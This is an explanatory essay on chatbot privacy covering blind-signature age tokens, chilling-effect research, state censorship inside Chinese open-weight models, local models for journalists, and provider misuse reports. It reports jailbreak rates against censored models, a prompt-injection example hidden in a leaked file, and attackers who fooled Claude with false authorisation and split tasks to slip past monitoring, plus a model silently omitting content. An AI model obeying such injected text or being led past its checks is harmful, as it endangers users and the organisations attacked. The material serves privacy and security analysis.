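The mathematics is short. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Call the token *t* and the blinding number *r*. Then:

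- the phone sends *b* = *t* × *r*^*e* (mod *n*);
- the issuer returns *b*^*d* = *t*^*d* × *r* (mod *n*);
- the phone divides by *r*, which leaves the signature *s* = *t*^*d* (mod *n*);
- the provider checks that *s*^*e* = *t* (mod *n*).

With toy numbers, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, where each result is the remainder after division by 33. The phone picks the token 5 and the blinding number 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and gets 28. The phone halves this to 14. The provider cubes 14 and gets 5, which matches the token, so the signature is valid.

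The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the provider saw only 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't tell that the two pairs belong together, because a different blinding number could have turned a different token into the same 7. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long and scramble the token first to prevent forgery. Apple's devices already use such tokens to show websites that a visitor is probably not a bot.

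With this method, the provider would know that the woman is an adult, and the issuer would know that she once asked for proof of age, but neither could connect her passport to her chats. The provider would still see her IP address and anything she wrote about herself, and if she were the only person to collect a token that day, the timing could identify her. People without documents would be no better off, because the issuer would still need some proof of age.

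A simple token does little to enforce bans. If the provider bans a user's account, she can ask the issuer for another token and open a new account that the provider cannot link to the old one. The provider also cannot stop an adult from giving a token to his younger brother, though the issuer could limit how many each person gets. If a user threatens someone, the provider has no name to give the police, who would have to trace her through her IP address or her messages.

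More elaborate credentials can enforce bans. In a 2024 paper on "personhood credentials", Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe a system that gives each person one lasting pseudonym at each service. A banned user who came back would have the same pseudonym, so the provider could refuse her without learning her name. Other services would see different pseudonyms, so they couldn't pool their records on her.

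A lasting pseudonym, like an identity check, would let the provider connect the woman's private account to her ordinary one. The provider still wouldn't have her name, but a single revealing message in either account could identify her in both. Mistaken bans would also be more serious. Today someone whom a classifier wrongly flags can open a new account, but with a lasting pseudonym she would depend entirely on the provider's willingness to hear her appeal.

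## Do people hold back when they think they are watched?

Civil libertarians assume that people who know a chatbot is monitored won't ask it some questions. The judges in the Tattered Cover case made a similar assumption about readers of controversial books. Lawyers call this self-censorship a chilling effect, and it matters most for political dissent, because it can keep critics quiet without the government having to punish them.

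Holding back is hard to measure because a question that nobody asks leaves no record. Most of the evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that the contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but most people had only just heard of it, so researchers could compare what the public looked up before and after the news.

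### Wikipedia readers after Snowden

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "Pakistan". He also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics from 1 to 5. On average, they thought reading about the topics was unlikely to cause trouble with the government (1.95), but were somewhat more inclined to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62).

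Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

*views* = β₀ + β₁ × *month* + β₂ × *after June 2013* + β₃ × *months since June 2013* + *error*

Here β₁ is the monthly growth before the disclosures, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in growth afterwards. If people were scared at first and then forgot about the disclosures, there should be a drop followed by unusually fast growth.

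With all 48 articles included, views dropped at once by 995,085 a month, or more than 30%, and then grew at a rate that Penney could not distinguish statistically from the earlier one. But two wars in Gaza distorted these figures by raising views of the article on Hamas from about 72,000 in an ordinary month to 928,533 in November 2012 and more than 1.2 million in July 2014. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from growing by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. Leaving the article out was reasonable, but the evidence of a worsening long-term trend depends on that choice.

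Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% that June. Subtracting this leaves a drop of about ten percentage points that might be due to Snowden's disclosures.

Penney's comparison groups mostly support his conclusion. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by only 2%. Articles about domestic security agencies support it less clearly, because their views fell by 19% in one version of the analysis, against 26% for the most sensitive terrorism articles. Penney calls the 19% fall statistically insignificant in the text but marks it as significant in his table. When he corrected for similarity between neighboring months, that fall shrank to 7%, while the fall for terrorism articles stayed at 25%.

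The decline has other possible causes. According to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift would produce a gradual decline, not a sudden one, so it mainly weakens the long-term claim. The Boston Marathon bombing may also have raised interest in terrorism in April and May 2013, making June look worse by comparison. Penney acknowledges that he can't tell whether readers who avoided Wikipedia found the same facts elsewhere.

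A short-term effect of perhaps 10% is plausible, but a permanent one would need data from well after August 2014.

### Google searches

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by the privacy activist Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker, tracked Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the same Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches, and young professionals asked to suggest embarrassing topics. Nearly 6,000 online workers then rated how much trouble each term might cause. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 out of 5 for trouble with the government, while "pork", also on the government's list, scored 1.16.

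Their model is

*search volume* = β × (*sensitivity of the term* × *after 6 June*) + *term* + *country* + *week* + *error*

The keyword, country and week terms control for differences unrelated to Snowden, such as a general dip in searching over a holiday. β then measures how much more the sensitive searches changed than the others.

Searches that raters thought could cause trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's index, where the average was 13. Marthews and Tucker describe this as a fall of roughly 10%. The fall in the United States was larger, at 3.3 points, and was about as large in the first five weeks as over the rest of the year, so it doesn't seem to have faded by December. Marthews and Tucker also ran the same test on 2012 data, as if the disclosures had happened that June, and found no effect. This makes a seasonal explanation less likely than it is for Wikipedia.

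But the details changed between versions of the study. In the 2015 version, people abroad also searched less for terms that might get them in trouble with a friend, but Americans did not. *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, by the statistician Thomas Lumley (2014), described earlier results in which the change appeared only in the United States and included embarrassing searches. Lumley remarked that either something else was going on or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. Penney, citing another version, gives the overall fall as 5%. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

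Another study, *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed American web users until January 2014 and found that their interest in privacy soon faded, even though news coverage didn't. Use of Tor, a network that hides what people do online, rose by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks. But installing Tor takes some effort, so people could well have skipped it and still avoided typing "pipe bomb", which takes none.

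Surveys disagree about how many people changed their behavior. PEN, an organization of American writers, found in November 2013 that 28% of the members who responded had censored themselves. In a later Pew survey, 13% of Americans who had heard about the surveillance said they had avoided certain terms online. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 70.7% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet activity, but 89.1% said they had not changed their behavior. Some of them may not have wanted to tell a stranger that they were hiding something. Writers who felt strongly about surveillance may also have been more likely to answer PEN's survey.

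In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 book chapter, Marthews and Tucker say this research lets politicians move from debating whether a chilling effect exists to debating what to do about it. That is fair if a chilling effect means only that some people held back for some months. But deciding what to do also requires knowing how many people did so and for how long, which is much less clear.

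### What people withhold from chatbots

These studies concern a spy agency and single-word searches. A chatbot user is more likely to worry about a company's reviewers, and also gains more by confiding, because a detailed question usually gets a better answer.

The ideal experiment would tell a random half of a chatbot's users that a person might read their conversations, then compare what the two halves asked. Gale Lucas and colleagues did something similar in 2014, well before modern chatbots. Participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that the interviewer was fully automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly, even though both groups saw the same face on the screen.

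*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as a friendly stranger in each session with one that promised to get to know the user. When the first conversation was about emotions, people felt more comfortable confiding in the stranger. This suggests that a chatbot's memory can put people off, but the experiment measured how comfortable they felt and didn't involve the police or a company's reviewers.

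In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers added a privacy panel to a chatbot. Seven participants said it had made them think more about privacy and be more careful about what they submitted. One had started removing or faking private details in prompts. These are self-reports from after a study on privacy, which are weaker evidence than a record of what participants typed a month later. They also suggest a milder form of self-censorship than civil libertarians describe, since a user who changes the names in an email still gets help with it.

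Many people reveal a lot about themselves even after a clear warning that their chats will be recorded. The WildChat project gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers collect and publish their conversations. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests in these chats. Some users described their sexual preferences or drug habits. However, users didn't have to give their names, and people who worry about privacy presumably stayed away.

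Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection of those with a therapist. That October, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. People evidently still discussed suicide with ChatGPT after Altman's warning, though others may have decided not to.

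This evidence makes it hard to argue that monitoring has silenced chatbot users in general. Part of the reason may be that most people don't understand the risks, as Christakis points out. If so, self-censorship could increase as more people learn about arrests like the one in Florida.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Most users have little reason to fear the police, but a woman whose husband is a sheriff's deputy may have good reason to. If she decides not to ask ChatGPT how to leave him, her decision will barely change the results of a study of millions of searches.

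### When the state is the threat

Political dissidents are in a similar position. Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public and finds someone using it for illegal activity must take action against that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. Chinese law treats a good deal of peaceful criticism as illegal, so a provider might have to report a user for planning a vigil. OpenAI's policy on police referrals, by comparison, concerns violence.

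A provider's records can help a government imprison a critic. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the Chinese government's instructions on how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. If he had first asked a hosted chatbot to translate the instructions, the police could have requested the record of that conversation too.

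Democracies also try to identify their critics. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security subpoenaed Meta for the identities of people whose accounts reported on immigration agents in Pennsylvania. It withdrew the subpoenas in January 2026, after a legal challenge. A subpoena to OpenAI could identify a ChatGPT user in the same way.

Officials also use hosted chatbots directly against critics. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to work on software for monitoring protests in Western countries. In October 2025 it described a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who wanted help with a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority that China has detained in large numbers. It said another user wanted to find out who funded an X account that criticized the government.

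OpenAI discovered these projects because it examines what its users type, so in these cases monitoring probably helped dissidents. Its investigators thought the protest-monitoring software ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A police department can download a model as easily as an activist can, and no provider will see how the department uses it.

The case for local inference is still strong for a dissident who wants to ask questions. She may be unable to reach a hosted service abroad, or using one may attract attention, and a domestic service may have to report her.

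### Censorship inside a downloaded model

Many popular open-weight models come from Chinese companies, whose chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" under the same 2023 rules. A company can enforce this with a filter on its server, which users bypass by downloading the model. It can also train the model to avoid certain topics, and the downloaded model will still avoid them.

DeepSeek seems both to block some questions and to leave sensitive material out of its answers. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers submitted 646 politically sensitive topics to the company's hosted R1 model in early 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sometimes the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", apparently from a filter on the server. Other times, the reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer left out. Such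 an omission is worse for users than a refusal because they may not realize that anything is missing.

Newer Chinese models also refuse far more often when the subject is China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports the following rates for requests in English. The last column gives the share of each model's refusals that the researchers later overcame with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions.

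| Model | Refused, Chinese subjects | Refused, foreign subjects | Refusals overcome by a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 87.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 67.6% |

A downloaded copy of a model may refuse less than the hosted version because it has no server filter. Jailbreak rates are also high, so a persistent user can often get an answer. On a laptop, she can try as many wordings as she likes without a provider flagging her account, but she has to know that there is something to look for.

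Not every Chinese model behaves this way. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to refuse and gave them to QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen Square. Its other answers may not have been candid, because a model can answer a question by repeating the official line. Alibaba's later models, such as Qwen3.8 Max, may also be less open about these topics.

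Retraining can remove much of the censorship. For its version of R1, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, then trained the model on about 40,000 prompts about them. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of this model alongside DeepSeek's own model of the same size. When DeepSeek's model refused a question, it nearly always stopped reasoning almost as soon as it started. Perplexity's version resisted the censorship, but a quantized copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's position.

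Quantizing a model means storing its parameters with less precision so that it needs less memory. Most people who run large models at home use quantized copies because the full versions don't fit on their machines. These copies may therefore bring back some of the censorship that retraining removed, even if the company that retrained the model tested its own version carefully. Users can check by asking their copy a few questions they already know the answers to.

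She can also choose a model from another country, though this may only change which subjects it refuses to discuss. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, while the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when the question was in Russian. Some apparent refusals occurred because the model lacked information about the person.

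A student in Beijing who asks a local copy of R1 about 1989 may get no useful answer, but no company will have a record that she asked. If she also has a French or American model on her laptop, she can ask it the same question and compare the answers.

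## Running an open-weight model at home: what it protects and what it does not

Suppose a source sends a reporter roughly 300 leaked documents about a property company. She wants an AI model to summarize them and suggest where to look first, but her newsroom won't let her upload them to a hosted model.

Ben Werdmuller, who leads technology at a nonprofit newsroom, writes that it has banned hosted models for reporting notes and information about sources, and has turned off the AI assistants in its cloud services. He doesn't trust the vendors, but he thinks the rule would make sense even if he did, because a vendor holding the documents might receive a subpoena in a criminal case and the newsroom might never find out.

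So the reporter installs LM Studio on her laptop and downloads an open-weight model.

### A test with 292 documents

Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tried something very similar in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*. They ran three open-weight models on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, using two collections of documents. The first had 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, including legal filings, building designs and letters. The second had 64 articles and reports on the environmental impact of AI.

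In their system, the model first outlines the collection and plans five to seven lines of search. It runs each search separately and writes a report on it. A further step scores these reports, and the model writes a summary that merges the ones that pass. Each claim has a code that points to its source passage so a reporter can check it. A full run typically took two to three hours.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B did best. On the golf course documents, the passages it cited supported 98% of its claims, and its reports contained the equivalent of about one minor fabrication each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did nearly as well on those documents but far worse on the environmental collection, where it often referred to facts and documents that its searches had not found. The researchers suspect that these came from its training data, which probably covers AI and the environment much better than planning permission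 in Aberdeen. If so, a small model may be more reliable on leaked documents about an obscure subject than about a well-known one. Google's Gemma 3 12B ran out of memory on the golf course documents.

Even Qwen added two severe fabrications and an invalid citation when it merged its golf course reports. The models also focused on building plans and permits and overlooked less common material. That is a serious weakness for a reporter, because the best story may well be in the one document unlike the others.

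### How much memory a model needs

The main limit on what the reporter can run is her laptop's memory, which has to hold all the model's parameters. The calculation is simple:

*memory in bytes* = *parameters* × *bits per parameter* ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits per parameter, a common level of compression for home use. At the 16 bits that many developers use, it needs 54 GB. A model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits.

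Actual files tend to be larger, because compressed models usually keep some parameters at higher precision. The programmer Simon Willison used a 4-bit copy of Qwen 3.8 27B that took up 17 GB (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). Inkling 2 Mini, a laptop model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 GB (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*).

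The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. For every token, which is a word or a piece of one, it stores numbers that it reuses to produce later tokens. A model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer at two bytes each needs 64 × 2,048 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of leaked documents would take about 26 GB, nearly twice as much as the compressed model. Many newer models store much less, but long documents still slow them down. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a post on Hugging Face, reports that high-end MacBooks lose 30% to 50% of their speed after about 10,000 tokens.

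Programs for running local models often set a low limit on how much text the model can handle at once, to save memory. LM Studio's default was 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and Willison found that Qwen used them all on reasoning before it answered even mundane questions. After he raised the limit, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Lowering its reasoning effort from the default of "extra high" would have helped, but a reporter new to local models might conclude that her model was broken.

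The next table applies the formula to some open-weight models. A top-end laptop here means a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, and a workstation means a desktop computer whose professional graphics card has about 96 GB of its own memory.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Laptop with 32 GB |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 16.5 GB | Laptop with 32 GB |
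| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 58.5 GB | Top-end laptop or workstation |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | Top-end laptop or workstation, but only with heavier compression |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | Neither, in practice |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 850 GB | Neither |

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits because a volunteer compressed most of its parameters to about 2 bits each, which shrank the file to 81 GB. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that 4-bit compression typically lowers a model's score on a general index of ability by one to three points, and that this heavier compression lowers it slightly more.

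### How far laptop models lag behind

The gap between these models and the best hosted ones depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, introduced a harder version of its Intelligence Index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The best open-weight models that people could download scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. In November a newer hosted model took the lead with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

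Laptop models looked much better in August. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, when the best hosted model had 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Willison (2026) pointed out that this put it within a point of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which no laptop can hold.

One reason for the difference is probably that 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train their models on. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail by about eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, counting open-weight models of any size. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind.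 It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

The new index also includes more long tasks that a model has to complete on its own. On a test of scientific work done through a command line, GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of the tasks and the best downloadable model passed 13%. The new index drops the old one's test of reasoning over long documents, so the old index is arguably the better guide for someone who wants summaries. The reporter may lose fairly little by using a local model to summarize a file and cite the relevant pages, but she would lose much more by having it investigate the company on its own for an afternoon.

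Alex Ellis, who runs a small software business, says in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) that his professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but that he still can't trust the local model unsupervised. It sometimes makes things up or gets stuck in loops, especially when he compresses it enough to fit a consumer card.

### Which threats go away

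The table below compares a local model, in a program that saves its chats, with a temporary chat on a hosted service.

| Threat | Effect of running locally | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provider staff | Removed | No provider receives the documents |
| Breach at the provider | Removed | The provider holds nothing for thieves to steal |
| Civil discovery from the provider | Removed | The provider has no record to hand over |
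| Seizure of the device | Worsened | The saved chats are on the disk |
| Employer | Unchanged on a work laptop | Monitoring software can record the screen in both cases |
| Household member | Worsened | Anyone who can unlock the laptop can open the saved chats |
| Malicious software | Worsened | It can steal old chats as well as new ones |
| Network observer | Removed while offline | There is no traffic to watch |

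The reporter avoids the threats that worried Werdmuller. A company suing her newspaper can still demand her files, but only from the newspaper.

The three threats that get worse all do so because of saved chats. She can avoid most of the problem by turning off the chat history, or by deleting it and encrypting the disk. Local use would also compare less badly if she normally kept her ChatGPT history on, because anyone who opens a laptop logged in to ChatGPT can read it there. Police have recovered chats from users' own devices this way.

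Her saved chats can reveal things that the leaked documents on the same disk don't. If she asked the model which of the files someone in the accounts department could have seen, an investigator who reads that question will have a good idea of where her source works.

Encryption already hides the text of a hosted chat from network observers, such as the user's internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi. They can still see that the user is connected to ChatGPT, and when. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that the size and timing of encrypted data could also reveal a chat's topic. Running a model locally avoids both problems, although anyone watching the connection could see the user download the model.

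Downloading is also a risk, because a fake copy of a popular program may contain malicious software. EFF advises people to research a tool's developers and check that they have the right app. Some older model file formats can also run hidden code when opened. Most current downloads use formats designed to hold only data, which makes this less likely.

### How documents can still leak

Local AI software can leave behind more than chat history. The system that Hagar and colleagues built saves every plan and report as plain text, so that a reporter can trace how it reached a claim. She needs that record to check the work, but anyone else who reads it could use it to find the most important passages in the leak. If her laptop automatically backs up its folders to iCloud or OneDrive, Apple or Microsoft may receive a copy of the material she was trying to keep away from OpenAI, and that copy may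 remain after she deletes the original.

Telemetry is data that an app sends to its maker about how people use it. Much of it is harmless, such as a request to check for updates. A crash report is more worrying, because it can include part of what the program had in memory when it failed. An app that runs the model locally can still send this data, and most users have no easy way to inspect what it sends.

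Even a short web search can reveal a lot. Suppose the reporter asks who owns a shell company named in the documents, and the model looks it up online. The search engine then receives the company's name from her internet connection. If only a dozen people know that the company exists, the search suggests that one of them has leaked information.

The risk grows when the model can open files, send email or run other programs. EFF notes that many such agents need complete access to the device, including encrypted chat apps and offline notes. These agents can also follow instructions hidden in the material they read, a trick known as prompt injection. A leaked file might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to upload the whole folder to a certain address. A model without internet access can't carry out that instruction.

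Finally, a program that usually runs on the laptop may send a request to a hosted model when it is too difficult to handle locally, as Siri does. Even Ollama, which was built for local models, can cause confusion because it also offers models that run on remote servers in the same program.

Turning off the Wi-Fi shows that a feature can work offline, but not that it always runs locally when the laptop is connected. An app could also store its telemetry and send it once the laptop reconnects. The reporter should therefore stay offline for the whole session. This is practical with current models. Thinking Machines' researchers, for example, had Inkling 2 Mini build a small flight simulator during a flight, on a MacBook Pro in airplane mode. For the most sensitive leaks, she could use a second laptop that never goes online, and delete the files before using it for anything else.

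### A server run by colleagues

A newsroom might prefer to buy one powerful workstation for everyone to share. It could run a better model than most reporters' laptops can, and someone in the IT department could maintain it. People often call this local too, and the documents do stay in the building, but the newspaper controls the hardware instead of the reporter.

The colleague who maintains the server may be able to read her prompts, perhaps by accident while fixing a problem. He knows her name and what she is working on, and might recognize her writing even in a log without names. An OpenAI reviewer who saw the same prompt would probably know none of the people in it. Large providers also tend to restrict and record employees' access to data, while in a small office the administrator's password may give access to everything.

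A reporter might ask the model on her office server whether her symptoms could be a side effect of an antidepressant. If a colleague reads the question, she may have to face him at work, whereas she would probably never know or suffer for it if a stranger at a distant company read it. People who realize this may hold back more from the office server than from ChatGPT.

For the leaked documents, the shared server could still be the right choice. No outside provider can give them to the government, and any demand for them would go to the newspaper itself. The newspaper could turn off prompt logging, limit who can administer the machine, and record when administrators look at anything. None of this would help much if the leak concerned the newspaper's own management.

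### Who can afford this privacy?

Running a good model locally costs money. Epoch AI priced the gaming graphics card in its 2025 analysis at under $2,500, not including the rest of the computer. That figure may now be too low, because demand from AI data centers made memory scarce in 2026 and raised the prices of phones and computers. Higher phone prices especially hurt people who have no other computer.

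EFF also says that local models tend to require "some technical know-how to set up". Willison, an experienced programmer with a 128 GB laptop, had to find and change two settings before his model worked well.

The people with the most to lose from exposure often lack the money and skill to run a model locally. A newspaper can buy its investigative team new laptops, but someone facing deportation may have only a cheap phone and a free ChatGPT account. If providers and governments treated local models as the answer to every privacy complaint, such people would still depend on monitored services, and there would be less pressure to improve those services.

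Privacy on hosted services is unequal too, because consumers can't get the zero data retention that some businesses have. A person with a decent laptop can at least download a model without negotiating with anyone.

Defenders of local models can also reply that many sensitive tasks don't need an expensive machine. Translating a letter from a clinic or summarizing a tenancy agreement is much easier than scientific research. Qwen 3 14B needs about 7 GB of memory at 4 bits, and it handled the golf course documents reasonably well on a MacBook Air, which costs far less than Apple's most expensive laptop.

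Small models are also improving quickly. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on one version of the Intelligence Index for an open-weight model that fits a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47, with no increase in the laptop's maximum memory. Models for cheaper machines have improved too. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives K2 Horizon 7B, which needs only 3.5 GB at 4 bits, a score of 263 on a different index. Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times the size and was among the best models for laptops in May, scores 254. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes a version of Qwen3.8 27B that the company compressed to 5.9 GB, or less than 2 bits per parameter. PrismML calls it by far the strongest model for its size at working with files and tools, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

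This is a good reply for tasks where the user can check the answer. The reporter can trace each citation to a document, and her editor will ask whether she did. The woman from the earlier example, who wants to know whether a protective order would cover her children, may not be able to tell if a small model has invented a rule. For her, a stronger hosted model might be safer despite the loss of privacy.

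She could narrow the difference by downloading a reliable source for the local model, such as a legal aid group's guide to protective orders. The model could then answer from the guide and cite the page, much as it did with the planning documents. She would need to do this on a laptop her husband can't open.

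## The attacks that provider logs exposed, and what goes unseen on local models

Providers justify monitoring by pointing to users who do harm. They are a much smaller group than people who endanger nobody, such as a woman reading a legal aid guide on her own laptop or a reporter summarizing planning documents. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish accounts of the hackers, scammers and government agents they have found on their services, and these accounts are the best public evidence of what monitoring achieves.

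### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The attacker told Claude falsely that the work was authorized security testing. Claude then helped find weak points and copy files, and used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more.

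Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical clues with partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It doesn't say what first drew its attention or whether anyone paid. The ban came too late to stop the thefts Anthropic describes, so it mainly helped those the attacker would have targeted next.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among roughly 30 targets. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations a second.

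The sustained activity eventually exposed the group, although no single task would have, which is one reason providers want to store logs. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations and the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Monitoring probably protected some of the other targets, but so did Claude's mistakes, since it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

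### What monitoring stopped in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares four of them with the two from 2025.

| Operation | Targets | What alerted Anthropic | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organizations | Not disclosed | Theft of data and ransom demands |
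| Chinese espionage, 2025 | About 30 organizations | Sustained activity | A handful of break-ins |
| Russian espionage | More than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Not disclosed | Theft of emails and over 300,000 identity records |
| Lone hacker attacking European political groups | 42 organizations | Not disclosed | Access to at least 14 of them |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Radio listeners | A tip from outside investigators | Daily broadcasts |
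| Platform serving virus researchers | Not applicable | A classifier blocked a grant application | The project was probably under way |

In most of these cases, monitoring ended an operation that had already done damage. Propaganda can be easier to stop early, because a provider may see the text before the public does. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency and removed the agency's account before the sites had built a real audience, though they had published at least 8,913 articles.

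Monitoring also protected some people's privacy. The lone hacker stole about 140,000 records that included political opinions, and built a search engine to look up people linked to a political movement. For a month, the hacker used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. An identity check on those accounts would have identified the customers rather than the hacker.

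Bans don't necessarily keep people out. The developer of the virus researchers' platform regained access within days of the first ban and was soon using new accounts under different identities.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical. They can't show how many attackers the company missed, or how many innocent people's chats its staff read. Some of those people may not know they have used Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, and Anthropic's investigators found sensitive information in them. A customer who had downloaded Kimi and run it locally would have avoided having their requests forwarded.

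Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn pointed out in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) that outsiders can't test the monitors large providers run in-house, so they tested the systems they could access. They asked GPT-4 to sort prompts into harmful and harmless, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. A tool from NVIDIA wrongly flagged about 19%. These are older systems, and the harmless prompts in a test may not resemble real traffic. But even 1.5% would be fifteen times the false-positive rate in the earlier illustration about threats of violence.

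OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may interrupt legitimate work, sometimes work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky and monitors more of the surrounding context. It has also trained the model itself to refuse better. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Refusals by the model itself have little effect on users' privacy, because nobody has to read the conversation afterwards.

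### Do careful offenders move to other models?

A person whom one provider refuses or bans can try another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which ChatGPT refused to give. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Those reports also described a wider effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the organization ran itself.

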